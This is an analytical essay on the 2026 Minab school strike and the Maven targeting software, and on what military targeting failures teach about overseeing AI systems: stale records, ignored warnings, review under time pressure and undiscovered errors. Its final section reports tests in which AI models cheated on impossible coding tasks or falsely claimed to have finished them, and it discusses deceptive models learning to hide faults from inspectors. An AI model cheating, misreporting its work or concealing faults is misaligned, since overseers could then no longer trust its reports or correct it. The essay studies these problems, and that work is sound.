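Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault before the war, and that planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of the work in several minutes, and US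 forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

CNN reported in July that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old and that analysts had not managed to update every record, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The analysts started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense for targets that might move, since a missile launcher's coordinates may be wrong within hours, but it can miss a building whose use has changed while its coordinates remain accurate.

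The software staff used to develop targets displayed warnings that the old records needed rechecking. According to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of the CNN report, a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

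Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that around 200 people once worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm, and that the administration eliminated about 90% of the mission. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that the review didn't happen because of the cuts and because of a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. Even a full team of ten might therefore have missed the site if planners had not shown it to them.

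The strikes on the naval compound next to the school seem to have hit their intended targets. Satellite images described in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* show at least six precise strikes inside the compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk missiles on the school and its grounds. The planners were right that there was an IRGC base in this part of Minab, but wrong about one building at its edge.

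### What officials say, what the UN found and what the Pentagon has released

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and to more than two dozen other people who described targeting procedures or gave background. The officials blamed a buildup of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, and said they could not share everything. Nobody outside the government can check their account against the investigators' report.

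The leaks also don't explain why targeting officials missed the school. The Free Press Journal relays a New York Times finding that they used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date the imagery to about 2019, but commercial images already showed a playground in 2018. The official image may have been older than reported or too poor to show the markings, or officials may not have recognised a school in it. Only the first of these failures would have shown up as a wrong date.

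In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers the Minab strike and another in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. The mission also concluded that the United States had not met its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

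The Pentagon has officially released very little. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in March to share the truth and announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. ABC Color reports that Admiral Cooper linked the explosion at the school to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. The government has still not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

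The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official said the later delay was due to the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years. By early July the military had not ordered the fuller intelligence analysis that normally follows a notable strike. One source said this analysis could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Others complained that Central Command had restricted the findings to a few officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them.

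Bloomberg later reported that senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah. On 27 November, after the elections, EFE reported that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions.

### How much of the error was the software's

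Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. According to Military Times, former military officials blamed people, telling the news site Semafor that humans had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

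These positions conflict less than they seem to, because on every account the site was misclassified before Maven handled it. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are relevant to identifying tanks in images, but they have little bearing on Minab, where the error seems to have come from an existing record.

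The former officials' account of where the error began is therefore compatible with the investigators' account of why nobody stopped it. Bloomberg's sources could not explain why some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

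An expectation of that kind can do harm even when the software works exactly as its makers intended. Suppose that 2% of the records on a list are wrong, and that staff believe Maven catches 80% of wrong records and never flags a correct one. When Maven flags nothing, they will put the chance that a record is wrong at

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

If Maven does not check for such errors at all, the chance is still 2%, five times as high. The staff would have reasoned correctly from a false belief about what the software did. The functions Palantir added after the strike may have made that belief partly true.

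CNN reported that the target-development platform did display warnings about old records, which complicates this explanation. Staff who trusted Maven to find outdated data and commanders who set aside warnings about it made opposite mistakes, but both could have happened in the same headquarters if the people who expected a warning were not the people who saw one. Without the full report, it is hard to know how much weight to give each.

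Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. If Claude ranked the Minab site, it may have helped move the site up the list without anyone having asked whether its classification was still correct. No public evidence shows what the model did in this case. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation.

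The software also made it practical to assemble a long list quickly, but people decided to do so. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the office of the Pentagon's general counsel, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a response to an attack, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. The school was a fixed building on a list prepared in advance, so it would still have been there the next day if planners had removed it from the first day's targets for further checks.

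### A date check and a critic with the same database

One of the six claims in the drone workshop decomposition was that the newest evidence of use was recent enough for the command's rules. Checking the same claim for the Minab nomination would have exposed its weakness. The warnings CNN describes amounted to this check, but commanders approved the strike anyway.

The check would have shown that the evidence was old, but not that the building was a school. Most naval bases remain naval bases, so old evidence about them is usually still correct, and a commander who saw many such warnings might conclude that they could be ignored. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and one of those 600 has become a school. A commander who ignored every warning would be right about 599 of them.

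The warning would have been far more useful if it had blocked approval until someone looked at a recent image. Checking 600 sites for ten minutes each takes 100 hours, or five hours for each of 20 reviewers. American doctrine already has a similar rule for targets with outdated intelligence. The headquarters had the information and a procedure for acting on it, so the lack of a date check doesn't explain the error. But a senior officer could still approve the targets.

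A critic confined to the targeting database would probably have done no better. It could have objected that the evidence was old, but commanders had already set aside that warning. The classification, the coordinates and the known history of the compound all agreed, so the critic would have found no contradictions unless the file contained an image showing the playground.

The critic might usefully have asked why this particular building showed no recent sign of military activity, but could not have found the answer in the database. An IRGC base next door would also have produced plenty of signals, vehicles and personnel, which a critic could easily have attributed to the whole compound.

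Access to the 2019 note would have changed the result, because the critic would then have had two conflicting American records of the same place. Even a simple program that compared coordinates could have found the conflict, so connecting the two databases would have helped more than using a better model to read one of them.

### A random sample of 50

Suppose a headquarters had thoroughly checked 50 nominations chosen at random from 1,000. The chance that the Minab site was among them is

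50 / 1,000 = 5%.

Spot checks are a poor way to find one particular error, because the headquarters would have had to check 950 nominations, nearly all of them, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling could still have helped if other old records on the list contained similar mistakes. If staff had found one converted building in the sample, they would have known not to trust classifications of that age and could have rechecked the rest. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one such error, assuming that analysts recognise every one they see.

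| Wrong nominations among the 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 50 | 93% |

The true number for the opening day is unknown. Newswav describes a nearby clinic in the same compound that was also walled off from the base, between 2022 and 2024. Iran presumably has other military compounds whose buildings have changed use since 2013.

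Even with the site in the sample, analysts would have needed a recent image or another outside source to recognise the error.

Risk-weighted sampling would have improved the odds of catching the error. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 nominations, including the school, were buildings in or beside a town and had an outdated record. A sample of 50 from that group would have had a 25% chance of including the school. But there would have been little reason to sample such a small group, because checking all 200 at ten minutes each would have taken about 33 hours, which three people could do in one 12-hour shift.

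### A reviewer with commercial images and ten minutes

A reviewer who looked up the building would very probably have found the school. The Associated Press, quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, reported that online maps clearly labelled it a school and that the school's website was full of information about students and teachers. Newswav reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. LiFO reports that images from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, show dozens of people playing in the yard.

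Hindsight makes it easy to overstate this, since we know where to look and what to look for. The reviewer would have needed access to public websites, which may be difficult from a secure military network, and would have had to ask about the individual building rather than the whole compound. A reviewer who was asked whether the compound was an IRGC base could have looked at the images, seen the base and said yes. If the same reviewer had been asked what went on inside this building, with its own entrance and a painted yard, they would have had a much better chance of noticing the mistake.

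Some of the public information could even have misled a hurried reviewer. The journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that the school served the children of IRGC naval personnel. If so, a search might have turned up links between the school and the IRGC, and a reviewer who already believed the site was military could have taken them as confirmation. A reviewer needs time to recognize that teaching the children of military personnel doesn't make a school a military site.

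A command could test how much hindsight matters by giving analysts who have never studied the Minab strike a set of old IRGC sites, some still in military use and some converted to civilian use, with ten minutes to check each. The share of converted sites they found would be a fairer estimate of this check's value than anyone's confidence that it would have caught the Minab error. The analysts should also have to correctly identify the remaining sites as military.

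Civilian-harm specialists might have done the same work as this reviewer, and an online map would have been a natural place to start. Officials told Bloomberg that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. That uncertainty is reasonable, because the result would have depended on whether the specialists consulted outside sources or accepted the file's identification of the building and studied only its surroundings.

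### Unverifiable, or unverified

People could have verified the Minab nomination. Recognising a playground takes no special skill, so there was no capability gap. There was also ground truth, since several hundred children entered the building every school day. The approver had an information gap, because the 2019 note and the public evidence were not in the main database. But staff could have closed that gap with a search, and the warnings gave them a reason to try.

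Lack of time is a better explanation, but only for a single commander, not for the headquarters as a whole. One commander could not have verified 1,000 targets in a day, because at ten minutes each they would take 167 hours, or about a week without sleep. Fourteen reviewers could have done it in a 12-hour shift, and planners had longer than that for targets they chose before the war began.

The Minab error partly fits the original meaning of a scalable oversight problem, in which checking takes too much time or effort, because Central Command increased the output of its targeting process without increasing its checks to match. It does not fit the later, harder meaning, in which a person could not judge the work even with plenty of time. Debate and iterated amplification are mainly attempts to solve that harder problem, and Central Command could have found the school on a public map without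 either method.

The Minab error may not be typical of wrong nominations. It became public because the building was so plainly a school and so many children died there. If a strike hits an ordinary house because software misread a pattern of phone calls, reporters have no playground to find in old satellite images, and the military may record the dead as combatants. The errors that become public are therefore likely to be the ones that were easiest to verify. Central Command missed one of these, which is a reason to doubt how well its reviews would have handled harder cases.

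## What targeting experience teaches the overseers of AI

The world soon learned that the missile in Minab had hit a school. People who design oversight for AI often assume that somebody will likewise find out eventually whether a decision was right. They also tend to assume that staff will follow procedure when they are in a hurry, that a reviewer with doubts can refuse, and that mistakes come from the model. Armed forces have long worked under all of these assumptions, and the record, though patchy, gives reasons to doubt each one.

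### Whether anyone learns that a strike was wrong

After a strike, staff make a *battle damage assessment*, an estimate of what the weapon hit and did. If the force has no troops nearby, the estimate rests mainly on video and images from the air. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the military analysis non-profit CNA who has worked with the Pentagon on civilian harm, warned in *Improving Lethal Action* (2014) that the United States is then more likely to miss civilian deaths, including those of people it mistook for enemies. If an analyst already believed that a man was a militant, a video of his body gives no reason to think otherwise.

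The Intercept (2020) describes an unpublished Pentagon study that compared assessments from the air and on the ground in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases analysed, the first assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. This doesn't mean that 90% of strikes harmed civilians, and the study may have concentrated on cases in which ground forces had found something. The figure is also third-hand, made public through a report by two outside organisations. The same report found that American investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5% of the investigations it covered.

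An airstrike in Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 shows what a site visit can add. American forces bombed a building to kill two snipers on the second floor. According to a Pentagon report described by Defense Daily, the bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State (ISIS) had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. American and Iraqi forces had watched the building closely and said they did not know that civilians were sheltering there. Investigators had to visit the site to find the bodies on the lower floors. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that 100,000 American troops in Afghanistan had acted as sensors who could go and establish the ground truth, but that the military did not have that in Iraq and Syria.

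Official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ accordingly. The military counted 1,417 civilians killed in the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on the Pentagon's own assessments and on visits to a sample of strike sites. It found that the military had not counted hundreds of deaths in those countries and Afghanistan, and had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation.

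The gap is proportionally much wider in Somalia. By February 2020, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had admitted to killing two civilians there in more than a decade. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, put the number as much as 6,800% higher, which would be about 138. AFRICOM has since raised its figure to six, while Airwars has counted 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 civilian deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites the Guardian.

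The Airwars figures are upper estimates, and outside counts can be wrong too. AFRICOM argued in 2019 that al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group it is fighting, benefits from false claims of civilian casualties, uses old or doctored footage and forces some local people to lie (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). But the command does not seem to have investigated such claims very thoroughly. An internal list from around the same time, obtained by The Intercept (2019), covered 14 allegations from 2018. AFRICOM judged two credible, and there was no sign in the list that anyone had interviewed witnesses or relatives.

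Many cases never get a firm answer. The Guardian reported that American strikes on the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area but concluded that the evidence did not show it was more likely than not responsible. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 deaths, but on slightly later dates and from ground fighting as well as airstrikes, so its figures cannot show who caused the deaths.

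Whoever keeps the record has to decide how to count the dead whose status is in doubt. Lewis argues that they should count as civilians, because the law presumes civilian status. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected that this presumption is a rule for soldiers before an attack and shouldn't be used for statistics afterwards, since it is very unlikely that all the doubtful cases were civilians. The choice can affect the civilian share of deaths more than the firm evidence does. If a strike campaign kills 60 known militants, 10 known civilians and 30 people of unknown status, the share can range from 10% to 40%, depending on how the unknown cases are counted.

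AI developers have the same choice when they turn human judgements into training data. An output that no one has complained about may be right, or it may contain an error no one has found. Christiano and colleagues discarded comparisons their judges could not make, which kept guesses out of the data. A developer who instead labels every unresolved case "correct" trains the system to repeat any errors those cases contain.

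### Civilian deaths before and after Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

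| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The difference in the last row, between one in seven and slightly more than one in five, could easily arise by chance because there were so few strikes in the first period.

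Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

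The rule change could have raised the death toll even without new software. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, found that civilian casualties fell sharply after the Obama administration adopted a near-certainty standard there. If that standard saved civilians in Pakistan, loosening it in Somalia probably led to more civilian deaths there.

Removing the effect of the extra strikes would not isolate Maven's contribution. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have caused some of those strikes. Nobody outside the government can tell how many, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. But the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia,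 so the models may have done better there.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers people who claim it did, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm. The Pentagon could learn more by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and commanders. A company that gives its programmers a coding agent and relaxes its review rules in the same month will have similar trouble explaining a rise in bugs, unless it records which changes the agent wrote.

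### How a bad record can look good

The recorded error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that someone discovers. Suppose a headquarters approves 1,000 nominations and 50 of them, or 5%, are wrong. If investigators discover a fifth of those errors, which is 10, the recorded rate is 1%.

| True error rate | Share of errors discovered | Error rate on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | 5% |
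| 5% | one-fifth | 1% |
| 5% | one-tenth | 0.5% |
| 2% | three-quarters | 1.5% |

A headquarters that halves its investigations would appear to have halved its errors, even if it made just as many. The headquarters in the last row of the table makes the fewest mistakes of the four, but its record is worse than two of the others' because it looks harder for mistakes. This is a practical concern in Somalia. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) explains that AFRICOM has stopped giving casualty estimates to reporters, under a policy it calls temporary. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) adds that some announcements no longer give the specific area of a strike, which makes it harder for anyone else to investigate.

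Training targeting software on this record would make the problem worse. Of the 990 approvals that look correct, 40 are wrong. Suppose training removes only the kinds of error that investigators discover. The next 1,000 approvals would still contain 40 errors, but none would appear in the record. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in AI research agents. Training rewards whatever human judges approve, so they expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those the judges are least likely to catch.

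In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to drop it. They argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because a mistaken verdict that a powerful system is safe could lead someone to deploy it before anybody finds the mistake.

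A headquarters may learn something about its wrong approvals, but it learns almost nothing about its wrong refusals. If a reviewer turns down a supposed drone workshop, no one strikes it and usually no one goes to see what it was. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Banks have it too, because they find out whether someone repays a loan only if they made the loan. A headquarters could reduce the problem by continuing to watch a random sample of the places it decided not to strike.

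The software also rejects things before any reviewer sees them. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an exercise in which the team playing the enemy used an AI system to monitor a hotel's cameras. A member of the opposing team left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the video and recognised the person's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that the person had gone. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias because a person cannot give too little weight to an option that never appeared on the screen.

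AI developers have an advantage over military reviewers, who can't test a missile strike in isolation. When a monitor blocks a coding agent's command, developers can run the command in an isolated copy of the system and see whether it would have done damage. They can do the same with a sample of actions the monitor let through.

### What happens to the procedure when people are in a hurry

Researchers usually test an oversight method by having people or models carry out every step, but commanders under pressure skip steps. In the Israeli and American cases described earlier, commanders lowered the amount of human intelligence they required and approved targets despite warnings about old data. According to Talbert, "The AI already checked that" is among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. A tired officer who hears it may believe that skipping a check is harmless.

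The harm from skipping review depends on which decisions are skipped. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes 1,000 actions. Of these, 200 are urgent, and 12 of those (6%) are harmful. Of the other 800, 16 (2%) are harmful. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the harmful actions they examine, they will stop 21 of the 28. If the company waives review for urgent actions, they will stop only 12. Skipping one-fifth of the actions has cut the share of harmful actions they stop from 75% to 43%. Their catch rate on the actions they review is still 75%, so measuring only those actions would miss the drop.

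Some decisions are urgent. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw. The average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If an AI system writes a repair and a person needs two days to approve it, attackers may get in during those two days. The article concludes that in some circumstances human review causes the defender to lose.

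That argument supports automatic approval for some repairs, such as a change to an isolated machine that staff can easily undo. It hardly applies to a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. Talbert similarly distinguishes defence against incoming missiles, where seconds matter, from planned strikes, where he wants deliberate delay. He would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and have the approver state in one sentence why the target qualifies. He admits that people will find ways around such rules or follow them without thinking.

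A test of an oversight method should therefore include time pressure. Experimenters could tell one group of judges to finish as many cases as possible and another to take their time, then compare how often each group opened the evidence. They could also let the judges skip a step and record when they did. A two-minute method that catches fewer errors in the laboratory may do better in practice than an hour-long one that reviewers skip.

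### Whether the reviewer can afford to refuse

Judges in scalable oversight experiments are generally free to reject an answer. They lose nothing by doing so and may earn a bonus for being right, whereas an officer who refuses a target may have to explain the delay to a superior who wants more strikes. The artillery targeter could accept a target with a click, and he had little information that could have justified a refusal. Talbert notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will mostly approve.

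The chance of discovery affects this too. Suppose 5% of an officer's approvals are wrong, investigators discover a fifth of those, and superiors blame the officer for one in ten of the errors discovered. The chance that an approval will bring blame is then

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If one approval in 1,000 gets the officer blamed for a wrong strike, and superiors complain about one refusal in ten, a refusal is 100 times as likely as an approval to get the officer into trouble. The complaint may be much milder than the blame for a wrong strike, but it comes at once, and the officer will hear it often.

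When someone is blamed, it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Elish argues that, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, this one protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the criticism fell on the operators, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

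The targeting record only partly fits Elish's argument, because for most strikes nobody seems to take the blame. The New York Times found no record of wrongdoing or disciplinary action in the assessments the Pentagon gave it. After the military decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike of 2021, Lewis told PBS NewsHour that he was not surprised and was more concerned about the same problems recurring across thousands of strikes. Elish's argument may still describe the rare error that becomes a scandal, when the file contains one officer's approval and very little about the people who designed the queue.

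Programmers who use AI coding agents can be in a similar position. Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be reasonable. But each refusal interrupts the work, and a user who approves 200 requests a day is unlikely to read every command. If an unread command deletes a customer database, the log will still record that the user approved it.

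Human approval can become a formality even when no AI is involved. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems, which Pentagon rules did not let them access directly. It hired people in the United States, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes for them. According to The Cipher Brief, which cites a 2025 ProPublica investigation, the escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the code. They satisfied the rule that an American had to make the change, but they had no technical basis for refusing one. The account gives no figure for the harmful changes they let through, and escorts who could not read the code would have had difficulty noticing any.

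The Cipher Brief article argues that organisations should either slow the system or narrow its tasks until a person can really review them, or admit that the system acts on its own and hold its designers and commanders responsible. For coding agents, the first option could mean asking permission only for actions that nobody can undo, and letting the agent carry on with other work while it waits. The user would see fewer requests, and refusing one would disrupt the work less. A manager could check whether users really feel free to refuse by sending a few plainly harmful test requests on a day with a deadline and seeing whether users reject them.

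### Errors that do not come from the model

Before releasing an AI system, developers test the model by giving it difficult questions, trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour and measuring how often it fails. These tests may miss the main source of errors if it lies in the data people connect to the model or in the organisation that uses it. At Minab, an old database entry and a disregarded warning seem to have mattered more than any flaw in the software.

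People made many targeting errors before AI was involved. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children, believing this would prevent an expected attack. This record shows that putting a person at the last step does not guarantee a good decision. It isn't an argument against using better software, which might avoid some of these mistakes.

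Drones provide a closer parallel with AI evaluation. A task force of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued in 2014 that the criticism of drones for excessive civilian casualties had little basis in fact. It pointed to their precise weapons and their ability to watch a target for a long time. Lewis had analysed operational data from Afghanistan and found that drone attacks were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by manned aircraft. He agreed that drones had the advantages the task force described. He attributed the result to how the military used them, including its training, its tactics and the way it spread the work across distant teams, all of which could be improved without changing the aircraft.

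The public can read only a summary of the study behind that comparison. The study covers 2010 and 2011, and the comparison may not hold for other years or places. Still, the task force's reasoning also appears in AI development. A developer may show that a model answers accurately in tests and conclude that it will be safe in a hospital or a bank, without asking who will enter the data or what staff will do when the model is uncertain.

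Often nobody can say which part of the process failed. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the American military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because an AI system had led analysts to think the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system combined government intercepts with public information. The cause could have been a false report, a bad inference from true reports, or analysts who read too much into a tentative result. Retraining the model would help only if the inference was at fault. To find the cause, investigators would need to know what the system had retrieved, what it told the analysts and what they did next.

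Lewis found that military investigations in Afghanistan were meant to determine who was at fault, and investigators paid inconsistent attention to what others could learn. Early attempts to reduce civilian casualties relied on opinion rather than analysis of the incidents, and commanders fielded equipment that did little good. Forces in Afghanistan also did not seem to have picked up what others had learned at checkpoints in Iraq, and lessons from Afghanistan about air attacks did not reach the NATO countries that bombed Libya in 2011.

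He recommends standard questions for every incident report and an independent team with access to all the data. The team can find causes that look minor in any one case but turn up in many. Such a review in Afghanistan led to measures that reduced civilian casualties and made missions more successful. AI companies could pool incident reports in the same way, though they would have to reveal failures to competitors or to someone their competitors trust.

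### Limits of the comparison

We know mostly about targeting failures, which may make oversight look worse than it is. When a reviewer correctly refuses a target, there is no strike for reporters to investigate. Governments classify many successful operations, and sometimes the part software played in them. Manson revealed only in 2026 that Maven had been used in the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Even that episode is disputed. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the attack that followed killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

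Well-known failures can therefore show how oversight breaks down, but not how often. Using public data, CNA calculated that about 8% of American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2011 had caused civilian casualties, and that the figure fell sharply in 2013. Those casualties include bystanders near correctly chosen targets, so 8% is not the share of targets that were wrong. But the improvement, like the one in Afghanistan, is evidence that careful rules and good analysis can work.

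The comparison may also be too optimistic, because future AI models could mislead their judges deliberately. Some models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Those tests leave the model no honest way to succeed, so the rates in ordinary work may be much lower. Bowkis and colleagues do not treat such cheating as proof that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

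Their argument doesn't depend on deliberate deception either. An AI agent can make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. In one of their examples, an agent setting up a test for hidden scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Targeting staff have long experience of human errors, such as a copied report or a neglected file, but much less of errors like this.

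A deceptive model could also make investigation less useful. A headquarters that sends more people to visit the sites of its strikes should find a larger share of its errors, because the evidence there does not change in response to inspection. But if a developer inspects a deceptive model more closely and trains away each fault it finds, the model may learn to hide the rest. The share of errors discovered could then fall while the model's record appears to improve.
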